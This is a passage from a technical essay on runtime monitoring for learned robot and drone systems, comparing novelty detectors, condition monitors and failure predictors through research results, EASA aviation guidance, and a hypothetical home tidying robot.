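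Hodge and colleagues report that measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers choose, and that detectors still do worse on samples that resemble the training data than on very different ones. One cause is what they call the *feature gap*. Two objects with completely different meanings can have similar shapes or textures, and a detector that relies on those features will confuse them. A detector trained on examples of unfamiliar data may also do well on those examples and poorly on new kinds.

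A few hundred trials of a light check between 0 and 100 lux cover darkness well because it varies along one scale, although these trials, too, are limited to the lamps and rooms that the testers used. Testers can't cover unfamiliarity this way because it has no comparable scale. Conformal calibration limits only false alarms on normal runs, not how often the detector misses unfamiliar conditions.

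Even a detector that flagged every unfamiliar input would not fully support the claim that customers' homes resemble the test homes. Suppose the robot drops 1% of socks and 10% of mugs. In the test homes, nine objects in ten were socks and the rest were mugs, so it dropped 1.9% of objects. In a customer's home where those proportions are reversed, it drops 9.1%. Each mug is familiar, so the detector correctly raises no alarm, but the failure rate is nearly five times what the maker measured.

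To detect a change like that, the maker has to compare inputs collected over days or weeks with those from the test runs. Hodge and colleagues want runtime monitoring to cover single inputs and shifts in the whole distribution, over short and long periods. They contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot.

A novelty detector can still contribute measurable evidence if its maker words the claim narrowly. Hodge and colleagues recommend requirements such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, rather than "a robust OOD detector". For the tidying robot, the requirement might be to flag at least 95% of runs with each of 40 named objects, with false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs. If the requirement didn't name the objects, two testers could choose different ones and correctly report miss rates of 4% and 36%.

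This evidence also needs renewing more often. After each policy update, somebody has to refit a detector that uses the policy's features and repeat the trials with the chairs. The trials of the people detector remain valid as long as the maker doesn't change that detector.

### Why detector accuracy is not safety

Hodge and colleagues noticed that some researchers use a novelty detector's accuracy or recall to measure how safely a system will operate, which treats "familiar" and "safe" as the same thing. Accuracy can be misleading even as a measure of how well a detector recognizes novelty. If 10 runs in 1,000 are unfamiliar, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

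They also warn that a component that really is right 99% of the time may not be safe enough, because the other 1% can include serious hazards. They therefore recommend redundant monitoring, with novelty detection as one part of it. The number of errors matters less than what each one can cause, so missing a hundred balloons might do less harm than missing a single crawling baby.

An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe. Hodge and colleagues point out that a shift in the data can be beneficial, for example if a medical system's training data comes to over-represent a minority group. The maker therefore can't count each stop after a novelty alarm as a prevented accident in the safety argument. For example, a robot that stops 1,000 times a year under an unfamiliar black ceiling may not have prevented any accidents.

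Their review also found that most research measures how unfamiliar data affects the learned component, but not how it affects the whole system. This matters for a robot because, if the policy mistakes the hamster for a sock, the outcome depends on how hard the gripper can close. A mechanical limit on the gripper's force would reduce q, the chance that an undetected exit causes an injury, for every kind of small animal, including those the detector has never been tested on. That limit might strengthen the safety case more than a much better detector would.

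### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both kinds of check. Torens and colleagues quote its guidance on machine learning, which defines a declared domain by the "range and distribution" of its operating parameters. Objective EXP-05 is that a system can monitor whether its inputs stay within specified limits, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Objective DA-02 requires the applicant to write down operational requirements for the learned component, including monitoring the declared domain and detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

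For example, a home lit at 110 lux every evening is within the tidying robot's declared range but may be far from the light levels in its test runs.

Other objectives cover the rest of the argument:

- EXP-06 and EXP-07 ask for monitoring of the component's outputs and of its confidence, which is close to failure prediction.
- EXP-09 asks for recorded data that can explain the system's behaviour afterwards.
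- EXP-19 asks that users learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to act.
- SRM-01 and SRM-02 ask the applicant to decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection, and to add one if it does.

According to Torens and colleagues, the expected way to provide that extra layer is to disable the learned component and hand over to a backup, after showing that the protective measures are independent of one another. They leave open whether the component may be switched on again afterwards. A home robot would be unusable if it could not, because the robot could shut down permanently the first time a room was dim.

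Their flight tests give a reason to use both checks. On the flight with tape over the lens, the drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with its camera pointing straight down. Its altitude, speed and camera angle were all within the declared limits, so the blur could show up only in the images.

The team also labelled 587 randomly chosen images from the flights, in which mannequins stood in for people. The people detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In images taken within the written limits, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct. These results support the claim that the detector performs worse outside its declared domain. They don't include a miss rate for the condition monitor, because the team sorted the images after the flights. The detector still missed 13% of mannequins inside its domain, so an air taxi using it would need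 other safeguards. The tests also didn't use independent hardware for the monitor, which the team notes is important for certification.

EASA's objectives are guidance and not yet law. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) reports that the agency published its first draft rules for AI on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the draft as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet answered them by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

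In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the next issue of its guidance for ten weeks of comments. EASA says the draft adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The draft also covers what the agency calls Level 3 systems, or advanced automation. Ryan quotes the agency as saying that the user of such a system may be remote or absent, which is closer to a home robot's situation than a cockpit with a pilot is.

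The objectives leave much of the engineering to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the framework gives only limited guidance on defining the declared domain and tracing it through to the neural networks. An applicant who wanted to check the "distribution" of inputs would still have to choose a statistic and a threshold. Torens and colleagues similarly object that ASTM F3269-21, a standard for switching from a complex function to a simpler backup, leaves its users to set the switching thresholds.

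EASA does not regulate household robots, but their makers could borrow its distinction between range and distribution, and perhaps its principle of proportionality. Under that principle, the effort spent on assurance should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system, so the robot's people detector deserves far more testing than its ability to sort socks. The drone's fallback is harder to borrow because it hands control to a human pilot.

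### Safety-case patterns for learned systems

A *safety-case pattern* is a reusable template for a safety argument, with placeholders for the details of a particular system. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, wrote two patterns for cars that accept instructions in ordinary language. They applied the patterns to SimLingo, a VLA that drives in a simulator. Their hazard analysis examined what would happen if each of five system functions failed in each of nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing.

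One pattern is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as one that would cause a crash at an intersection. The other is used to argue that it follows safe ones, since a car that refused everything would never reach its destination. Similar patterns would help the tidying robot's maker argue that the robot refuses to throw a glass and agrees to pick up a sock. They would not help the maker show that the robot is still inside its declared domain, or that its inputs resemble those in the tests, because the owner might give a safe instruction, such as picking up the sock, in a room that is too dark for that domain, at 40 lux for example.

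The SimLingo safety case lists as context that the system runs in a particular simulator, that it uses a camera, and that other road users behave randomly. Readers of a safety case accept the context without a supporting argument, which is reasonable for a simulator because the team controls it. But in a home, a condition such as "no children in the room" can become false at any moment. A home robot's maker has to move such conditions out of the context and into the argument, with a monitor and evidence to support each one.

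*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) takes a similar approach for a self-parking car. It starts from a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object, and traces the causes with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a hazard. It then attaches measurable conditions to the causes, including rain, fog, light and speed, and divides each condition into numerical bands. Heavy rain, for example, starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour.

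While the car operates, a Bayesian network, which represents how probabilities depend on one another, combines the current measurements with doubts about the training data, the model and the tests. It estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The paper argues that a fixed safety case can quickly become obsolete, but this estimate changes with the weather and the light.

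For the tidying robot, the hazard could be that the arm hits a child behind the sofa. The causes might include dim light, a blocked view and a fast arm, and each would give the maker a condition to monitor and a reason to monitor it. A reviewer can then look for missing causes as well as missing conditions. However, the confidence estimate changes only with conditions that are in the model. If nobody included wet floors, the estimate would not change when the robot drove across one.

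### Incomplete lists and learned detectors

Critics of such arguments worry that a neat structure encourages more trust than the evidence deserves. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's paper, which refines the car's limits with rules learned from simulated drives, contains a small example. The rules give speeds to two decimal places, which makes them look more trustworthy than they are. As printed, one rule puts the car outside its domain above 43.79 km/h, while another puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if the rain is light enough, with all other conditions the same. The first rule is probably missing an upper speed limit.

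Omissions are harder to see than contradictions. The total of 2.1 undetected exits a year covers only the conditions on the tidying robot's list. If the kitchen end of the living room is wet three times a year and the robot has no way to detect it, the monitor misses all three occasions, and the true total is more than twice the calculated one. A reader of the table may question the figure for pets but easily overlook a missing row. Hodge and colleagues call the difference between what a maker intends and what it manages to specify a *semantic gap*, and they regard completing the specification as a challenge in its own right.

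Defenders of condition monitors can reply that a cleaner who read the list of conditions might notice at once that wet floors are missing, whereas nobody could notice this by reading a novelty detector's covariance matrix. This is a good reason to publish the list, but it doesn't limit the risk from conditions that every reviewer overlooks. The maker could reserve part of the injury limit for those conditions but couldn't use this argument to decide how much.

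A more serious problem for condition monitors is that some conditions require a learned detector. Three of these, the conditions on third adults, children and pets, account for nearly nine tenths of the undetected exits in the table. The 1% limit on missed children has much the same weakness as the 1% limit on missed folding chairs. It holds only for children like those in the trial, in similar clothes and postures and at similar distances, so the people detector needs its own declared domain.

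A condition monitor still has some advantage over a novelty detector. Two people who watch a recording will nearly always agree on whether a child was in the room, so they can count the monitor's misses, argue about whether the sample was fair, and add recordings of toddlers in costume if it had none. They might well disagree on whether the scene was unfamiliar to the policy, and more recordings would not settle the matter.

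A stricter condition could give the maker stronger evidence. If the robot worked only while the living-room door was shut and the owner had confirmed that no child was inside, the maker could calculate a door switch's failure rate in the same way as the light sensor's. The maker would still rely on the owner to check the whole room, including behind the sofa.

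## Which kind of monitor catches unforeseen conditions

A door switch guards against a hazard the maker foresaw. "Unforeseen" can mean at least four things, and a monitor that catches conditions that are unforeseen in one sense may miss those that are unforeseen in the others.

### Four kinds of surprise

| What nobody foresaw | Example | Monitor most likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A condition missing from the list | A helium balloon drifts at arm height | Novelty detector |
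| An extreme value of a listed condition | Low winter sun puts 20,000 lux on the robot | Condition monitor |
| A combination of permitted conditions | A black sock lies on a dark carpet in somebody's shadow | Failure predictor, perhaps a novelty detector |
| A new meaning for a familiar scene | A bowl on the floor is catching drips from a leak | None of the three |

The tidying robot's specification doesn't mention balloons, so all its statements stay true while a balloon floats past, and a monitor that checks them raises no alarm. A novelty detector has a fair chance of detecting the balloon, because the balloon is large, shiny and unlike anything in the training images. A failure predictor would raise an alarm only if the balloon made the policy's activations resemble those in recorded failures, which might not happen until the string was already around the gripper.

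The engineer who wrote "light ≤ 1,000" was probably thinking of bright ceiling lamps and may never have pictured January sun through a patio door, but the rule does catch it, because 20,000 lux is over the limit. A limit on a measured quantity covers every value of that quantity, including values nobody imagined, as long as the sensor can measure them. If the sensor can't read above 900 lux, it would report 900 and the monitor would raise no alarm.

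In the sock example, every condition is within its limit. A failure predictor could detect the problem if its recordings include the robot groping for objects it could barely see, whatever the reason for the poor view. A novelty detector might too, but a combination can be new without being far from the training data. Suppose a detector uses three yes-or-no features: dark object, dark floor and shadow. The training scenes contain either none of these or exactly two, in four equally common combinations. Each feature then appears in half the scenes, and no two features are correlated. A scene with all three has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3, the same as every training scene. Real data are less regular, but a detector that records only averages and pairwise correlations can still miss new combinations this way.

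The leaking bowl is the hardest case. The robot has put away thousands of bowls and picks this one up perfectly, but the leak then soaks the carpet. No declared condition has changed, the bowl's features are ordinary, and a failure predictor trained on completed pick-ups correctly predicts that this one will be completed too. If the camera can't resolve the drips, this is a concept shift, which no monitor can detect from the image alone.

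### Twelve flights over an airfield

The German Aerospace Center's drone test produced evidence on two of these cases. In October 2022, Torens and colleagues flew the same route twelve times, varying the height, speed, camera angle or lens. The network's declared limits were 20 to 50 metres for height, 10 metres per second for speed and 10 degrees for camera tilt.

| Flights | Height | Speed | Camera | Inside the declared limits? |
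|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° forward, then backward | No |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down, with tape on the lens | Yes |

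The first flight had no mannequins on the ground, and a power problem ended the seventh after two minutes. The camera recorded 6,993 images in all. The team labelled a random 587 of them by hand and marked 684 mannequins. A detection counted as correct if the area its box shared with a hand-drawn one was at least half the area the two boxes covered together.

Across all the labelled images, the network missed about 335 mannequins and made roughly 120 false detections. Keeping only the images taken inside the declared limits raised its precision from 0.74 to 0.96 and its recall from 0.51 to 0.87. These scores rose because the filter removed images in which nobody should have relied on the network, not because the network found more mannequins.

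The improvement also depends on how often the drone left its limits, which the team made it do on half the flights. If half the mannequins were in images taken outside the limits, the network's recall on those images was about 15%. In a service where only one mannequin in twenty appeared under such conditions, filtering would raise recall much less, from 83% to 87%.

These flights tested listed conditions at values outside their limits, which a condition monitor is good at detecting. The taped flight tested blur, which the flight limits didn't cover. Under the team's rule for keeping images, the blurred ones count as inside the declared domain.

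Only edge density revealed the blur, at no more than 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. The novelty detector caught a fault that the team and its experts had foreseen. When they chose the four image properties, the faults they wanted to filter out included blur, low contrast, bad exposure and noise from a damaged sensor.

The team also considered fixed limits on the same four properties. A written rule such as "edge density at least 0.05" would have separated the two sets of images as well as a curve fitted to the training data. In this test, the decision to measure edges mattered far more than the method of setting the limit.

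The result may not carry over easily to a home. The drone flew over an airfield with a fairly uniform background, and the team tested one fault at one strength. A thumbprint on the tidying robot's lens might give an edge density between 0.01 and 0.1, and a clean camera facing a bare wall might give a very low one.

The monitors also had no connection to the autopilot. The drone carried two flight controllers, one to fly it and another to supply sensor data to the monitors. Their warnings appeared on a video stream for an operator. The test therefore measured what the monitors could detect, but not whether the drone would have responded safely.

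### No score is sensitive to everything

A detector that checked different properties would still have depended on its maker's choice of what to check. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that every detector of the usual kind misses some kinds of out-of-distribution input, even if its maker knows the training distribution perfectly.

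A score-based novelty detector turns an input x into a single number φ(x) and raises an alarm when that number is extreme. If different inputs can share a score, then some distribution Q differs from the training distribution P but produces exactly the same distribution of scores. The detector's *power* against Q, the share of inputs from Q that it flags, then equals its false alarm rate. If it flags 5% of normal inputs, it also flags 5% of inputs from Q, which is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random.

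Images that differ from the average in different ways can have the same Mahalanobis distance. If brightness and edge density have a correlation of 0.8, an image two standard deviations above average in both has the same distance as one that is 1.26 standard deviations above average in brightness and average in edge density. All images at a given distance lie on an ellipse centred on the average. If every image in a home lay on the brighter half of its ellipse, and the distances were spread as they were in training, the detector would raise no more alarms than usual even though every image was brighter than average.

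The theorem concerns decisions about one input at a time. Averaging brightness over a day would reveal the problem in this home, but too late for a robot that has to decide now whether to move its arm.

A maker can add a second score, such as brightness, and flag anything extreme on either score. But each added check uses up part of the permitted false alarm rate, so the detector becomes less sensitive to some other change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that anyone comparing detectors has to specify which kinds of novelty matter.

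If the maker can specify Q exactly, the best possible detector calculates the ratio p(x)/q(x), how likely the input is under P compared with Q, and flags low values. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more inputs from Q at the same false alarm rate. But the maker can't build this detector for an unforeseen condition, because that would require writing down q(x) in advance.

Defenders of novelty detection can reply that the theorem guarantees only that some blind spot exists, and that the distributions in it may be contrived. Few homes would produce images arranged so neatly on their ellipses. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on which kinds of novelty homes contain, and somebody has to check that.

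### When detection is learnable

Other theoretical work examines which assumptions would be enough. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the performance of the best possible detector as it gets more data, whatever unfamiliar inputs appear later.

Without restrictions, detection of unfamiliar settings is not learnable. One obstacle is overlap, when the same image could come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar setting. Even without overlap, detection is not learnable in general, and a common type of neural network can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but the number of possible images is extremely large.

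Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They still advise that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm", and recommend different algorithms for different situations.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give a more optimistic answer in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, which separates two standards of success. Under the stricter standard, the maker can calculate in advance how many training examples will be enough. Under the looser one, the procedure always ends with a good detector, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will take.

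| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable eventually? | Learnable with a known number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and the probability density of one or the other varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
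| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No, with two or more measurements | No |
| As in the row above, and the familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

If the width of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, the detector accepts any input within that distance of a training example and flags everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, because all of them are farther than that from every familiar one. It raises many false alarms at first, but fewer as training examples fill the familiar region.

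Filling the region with examples can take an enormous amount of data. If the gap between examples is about a tenth of each measurement's range, a detector that measures four image properties needs an example in each of up to 10,000 small cells. With ten measurements, it needs examples in up to 10 billion. VLA-FAIL uses 1,024 features, though real images probably occupy only a tiny share of the cells.

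For a home robot, the width of the gap matters most. A balloon differs greatly from anything in the training images, so the favourable theorem may apply to it. A curled-up hamster and a rolled-up sock may be so similar that there is no useful gap between them. Light level has no gap, because it passes through every value between 110 and 90 lux. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks have convenient properties such as a wide gap. If so, a detector's benchmark score may be a poor predictor of how well it would do in a living room.

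### Strange images that a model rates as likely

A monitor can use a generative model, which learns to produce images like those in its training set, to estimate how probable each new image is and stop the robot when the estimate is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested such estimates and unexpectedly found that they can be higher for unfamiliar images than for images like those in the training set.

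They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number images. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means the model typically gave a house number a probability density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a new CIFAR10 photograph. A detector that flagged unlikely images would therefore have flagged the familiar kinds of photographs before the unfamiliar house numbers.

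Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. But the effect isn't symmetrical, since a model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely.

Part of the explanation is that these models assign higher likelihoods to simpler images, as *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that normalizing flows, the family of models that includes Glow, learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what an image depicts. A model trained on pictures of clothing rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothes.

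A likelihood-based detector on the tidying robot might mistakenly rate the view through a smeared lens as especially familiar, because a smeared lens or a bare wall gives a simpler image than a room full of toys.

The models never generate house numbers, even though they assign them such high densities. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the difference between density and probability. Suppose a model spreads 99% of its probability evenly along one metre of a line and the remaining 1% over a single millimetre beside it. The density is about ten times higher in the millimetre, but only about one random sample in a hundred lands there. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they can occupy a region with almost no volume, where the density is very high but the total probability is negligible.

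Kamkari and colleagues estimate the number of independent directions in which the model lets an image vary. They accept the image as familiar only if both this number and the density the model assigns to the image are high. Their method matched or beat other detectors built on the same models.

Researchers disagree about whether better models would solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to estimation error. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR10's distribution, however long they sampled, so a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. If they are right, improving the model should eventually help.

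Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, are more sceptical. A density model estimates p(x), how common x is among familiar inputs, whereas detection depends on whether x is more likely to have come from somewhere else. Their example uses two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar inputs centred on 0 and another for unfamiliar inputs centred on 2. A detector that uses the correct curve for familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. One that uses a badly wrong curve, centred far below 0, flags only high values and has an AUROC of 0.92. When the team made a density model of real image features progressively worse, its detection also improved.

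Both arguments can be right about different cases. The bell curves overlap, and Zhang and colleagues agree that a wrong model can detect unfamiliar inputs better than a perfect one when those inputs overlap with familiar ones. They doubt that photographs and house numbers overlap. In a home, where a sock can look like a hamster, some overlap seems likely.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes several earlier remedies, such as correcting for image complexity or comparing the likelihood with that from a second "background" model. Correcting for complexity helps when novel images are unusually simple, so it relies on a guess about what novel images will look like, as expected from the theorem on blind spots.

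### The semantic gap and the feature gap

VLA-FAIL's novelty detector avoids part of this problem because it measures distances between a policy's features instead of estimating the likelihood of whole images. But features have their own weakness, the feature gap, which Hodge and colleagues contrast with the semantic gap in written specifications.

The semantic gap is the difference between what a system's maker intends and what the maker specifies. The tidying robot's maker wants it to work on safe floors but specifies "hard floor or short carpet", which includes a wet kitchen floor. The gap can widen after the robot goes on sale, for instance if its novelty detector keeps learning and so changes what the system was specified to do.

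The hamster and the sock are an example of the feature gap. They differ greatly in meaning, but if both require the same grip, training does little to make a policy represent that difference.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the feature gap by testing whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar to a network trained to distinguish aircraft, cats and trucks. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had learned features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs share many of those features with cats.

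The problem is smaller in larger networks but doesn't disappear. To find the best result any method could achieve with a given set of features, the team trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would never have the unfamiliar ones during training. On the hardest comparison, the classifier's error was still more than 5%, even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet images.

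A detector may also fail to use information its features do contain. When the team kept only the features that best revealed a particular set of unfamiliar images, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a selection that helped with one set made detection worse on others, such as close-up textures. A maker would need to know what the novelty looked like before choosing the features, just as the drone's experts had to think of blur before choosing edge density.

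Using the network's confidence instead of its features doesn't solve this, because uncertainty about which label to choose is different from unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues found that networks could be as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images, and less confident about familiar photographs that contained several objects.

### Showing the detector examples of novelty

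A maker might try to close the feature gap by training the detector on unfamiliar examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly classed bottles and cans as "anything else", but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Robot detectors can have the same limitation. Zhu and colleagues trained their detector on seven predefined kinds of change, so it tests for those foreseen conditions more than for novelty in general. It can identify which kind of change occurred, which helps in choosing a fallback, but its results on those seven provide little evidence of how well it would detect other kinds.

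Large pretrained models seem to need less help. Hodge and colleagues describe work by Fort and others in which CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, detected with over 90% accuracy unfamiliar images that were close to the familiar ones. It needed only the names of the unfamiliar classes. Supplying names is far less work than collecting photographs, but a maker who can name a class such as "hamster" has already foreseen it and could add "no pets" to the list.

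A foreseen condition such as "no pets" needs a detector, and a list of names is a practical, easy way to build one. But the list doesn't protect against animals, or anything else, that nobody thought to name.

### Why the closest cases are hardest

Researchers call an unfamiliar input *near* if it resembles the training data and *far* if it does not. Hodge and colleagues say the gap in performance between the two is still an open problem. Dangerous cases can easily be near ones, because a tiny change in an input may be enough to make a model recommend an unsafe action.

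A detector sensitive enough to react to the faint differences in texture between fur and wool may also react to camera noise or a new lamp. Hodge and colleagues call this the sensitivity-robustness dilemma. It is the reverse of the black-ceiling problem, because the features that would reveal the hamster may also trigger needless stops.

Narrowing the declared domain would avoid some near cases. If the maker restricted the tidying robot to rigid objects, the robot would leave the socks on the floor, but it would no longer have to tell one soft bundle from another.

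### Familiar objects, new meaning

The bowl under the leak is an extreme near case, since everything in the image is familiar. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) calls such cases *semantic anomalies*, meaning unusual combinations of individually familiar observations that mislead the system as a whole. Its driving examples include a stop sign printed on a billboard and traffic lights carried on the back of a truck. A perception model that recognised both objects and estimated its own uncertainty perfectly might not flag either. The car goes wrong because it doesn't account for how the object relates to its surroundings.

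The paper proposes having a large language model reason about what the robot has observed. Such a monitor compares the scene with general knowledge about the world, so it doesn't need a list of conditions or the policy's training data. Given a description of a bowl on the floor, a damp patch and water falling from a radiator, it could plausibly infer that the bowl should stay where it is.

Such reasoning can be slow. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a two-stage design by Sinha and others, in which a small, fast classifier looks for anomalies and a slower language model runs only when the classifier finds one. The classifier was better at detecting failures than GPT-4, then a leading language model. This design saves time, but the language model never runs if the classifier misses the bowl.

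Robot policies themselves handle changes of meaning badly. *HazardArena* (2026) tested several VLAs on pairs of scenes that called for similar movements, where the action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. Further training on the safe scenes made the policies better at the safe tasks but also more likely to carry out the hazardous ones. A monitor that treats smooth, confident movement as a good sign could therefore miss these hazards.

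The benchmark also tested two remedies. The first was a safety layer that used a vision-language model to check actions at runtime, but it had the model's blind spots. The second was training the policies to refuse hazardous tasks, which led them to rely on surface patterns instead of the hazard itself. Similar problems appeared on a physical robot arm, so they weren't just products of the simulator.

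A reasoning monitor is therefore the most promising candidate for the leaking radiator, but its misses, like a novelty detector's, are hard to measure. Nobody can draw a fair sample of all the ways a familiar object might take on a new meaning. The monitor also needs evidence to reason from. If the drips are too small for the camera to detect, the owner will have to tell the robot to leave the bowl alone.

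## Deriving the declared domain from data

A maker usually writes the declared domain first and then collects data to cover it. Some researchers instead derive the boundary from recorded or simulated runs, but still express it as an explicit region that a monitor can check. The data may reveal interactions between conditions that nobody thought to write down, such as a black sock on a dark carpet in shadow.

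### Drawing a boundary around recorded conditions

Suppose the tidying robot's maker logged the light level and the arm's speed in every successful test run, and the arm moved fast only in rooms above 300 lux. Separate limits on light and speed would permit a fast arm at 120 lux, although no run included that combination. A boundary drawn around the recorded points could exclude it.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe a way to draw such a boundary. They work at the German Aerospace Center, which also ran the drone tests. Their method needs four inputs from the maker:

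- recorded operating conditions that belong in the domain, each a point with one number per parameter;
- any recorded conditions known to lie outside it;
- the resolution of each measurement;
- the largest acceptable share of ordinary conditions that the region may wrongly exclude.

The method sets aside some of the good records for calibration, then merges any remaining records that are too close together for the instruments to distinguish. Otherwise, a robot that stood still for an hour would fill the data with near-copies and distort the typical gap between points.

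Each remaining record xᵢ gets a bell-shaped hump:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The exponent contains a squared Mahalanobis distance, measured from one record instead of from the average of all records. Σᵢ sets the hump's width. With 1,000 records, the widest humps have a standard deviation of about 2.6 times the typical gap, enough to bridge the space between neighbours. Isolated records get much narrower humps, so a single unusual run adds little to the domain.

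The humps combine into one score between 0 and 1:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

A condition one standard deviation from a single record scores 0.61. If it is also two standard deviations from another record, its score rises to 0.66.

The method then applies the consistency constraint, which requires every condition known to lie outside the domain to score no more than a chosen maximum, such as 0.01. If any scores higher, the method finds the highest-scoring one, shrinks the hump that contributes most to its score, and checks again. Christensen and colleagues prove that this always ends after a finite number of steps.

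The last step sets the threshold by conformal calibration. With 99 calibration records and a 10% limit on wrongful exclusions, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new condition is inside the domain if it scores at or above the threshold. As with novelty detectors, calibration does not limit wrongful inclusions.

### Results on simple shapes and aircraft data

The team first tried to recover known shapes, including a ring, two separate discs and a banana-shaped band. The usual simple alternative is a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every record. For the two discs, the overlap between the recovered and true regions, divided by their combined area, was 0.86 with the new method and 0.49 with the hull, which also enclosed the empty space between the discs.

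More parameters made the task harder. On a five-parameter shape with 1,000 records, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the test points outside the true region. Calibrated thresholds accepted at most 6% of outside points in a separate set of tests that included this shape.

The aviation test used records from two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that tells an aircraft to climb or descend and one that tells it to turn. The team tested each region on a million points, some outside the known limits.

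| | Climb or descend | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points inside the known domain | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted points that were inside the known domain | over 99.9% | over 99% |
| Points in the known domain that the region accepted, at a 10% exclusion limit | 59% | 46% |

The regions therefore accepted almost nothing outside the known domain but rejected about half of what was inside it. Christensen and colleagues explain that the recorded flights never visited large parts of the domain. More records from the same source would barely improve coverage. At the lowest threshold, a region built from 5,000 records covered the same 63% of the climb-or-descend domain as one built from all 622,110.

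A written list of half a dozen lines could have described the known domain in this test perfectly, because in both systems the domain is a range for each parameter. The method's advantage appeared when the team cut a hole in the climb-or-descend domain by removing cases in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and within eight seconds of their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of new points from the hole, while the new method accepted 4.2%. When the team added the removed records as examples of conditions known to be outside the domain, the new method's rate fell to 0.55%.

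In 72 further tests, the constraint excluded at most 5% of the good points that the region had previously accepted. But it works only around recorded bad conditions. If nobody tested the tidying robot on a wet floor, the method has no wet-floor record to exclude.

A much simpler score, the distance to the nearest few records, ranked the test points almost as well as the new method. On the four two-dimensional shapes, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.970 to 0.991, compared with 0.970 to 0.992 for the new method. The reasons to use the more elaborate method are therefore its consistency constraint and reproducible construction, more than its accuracy.

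### Whether a learned detector needs its own domain

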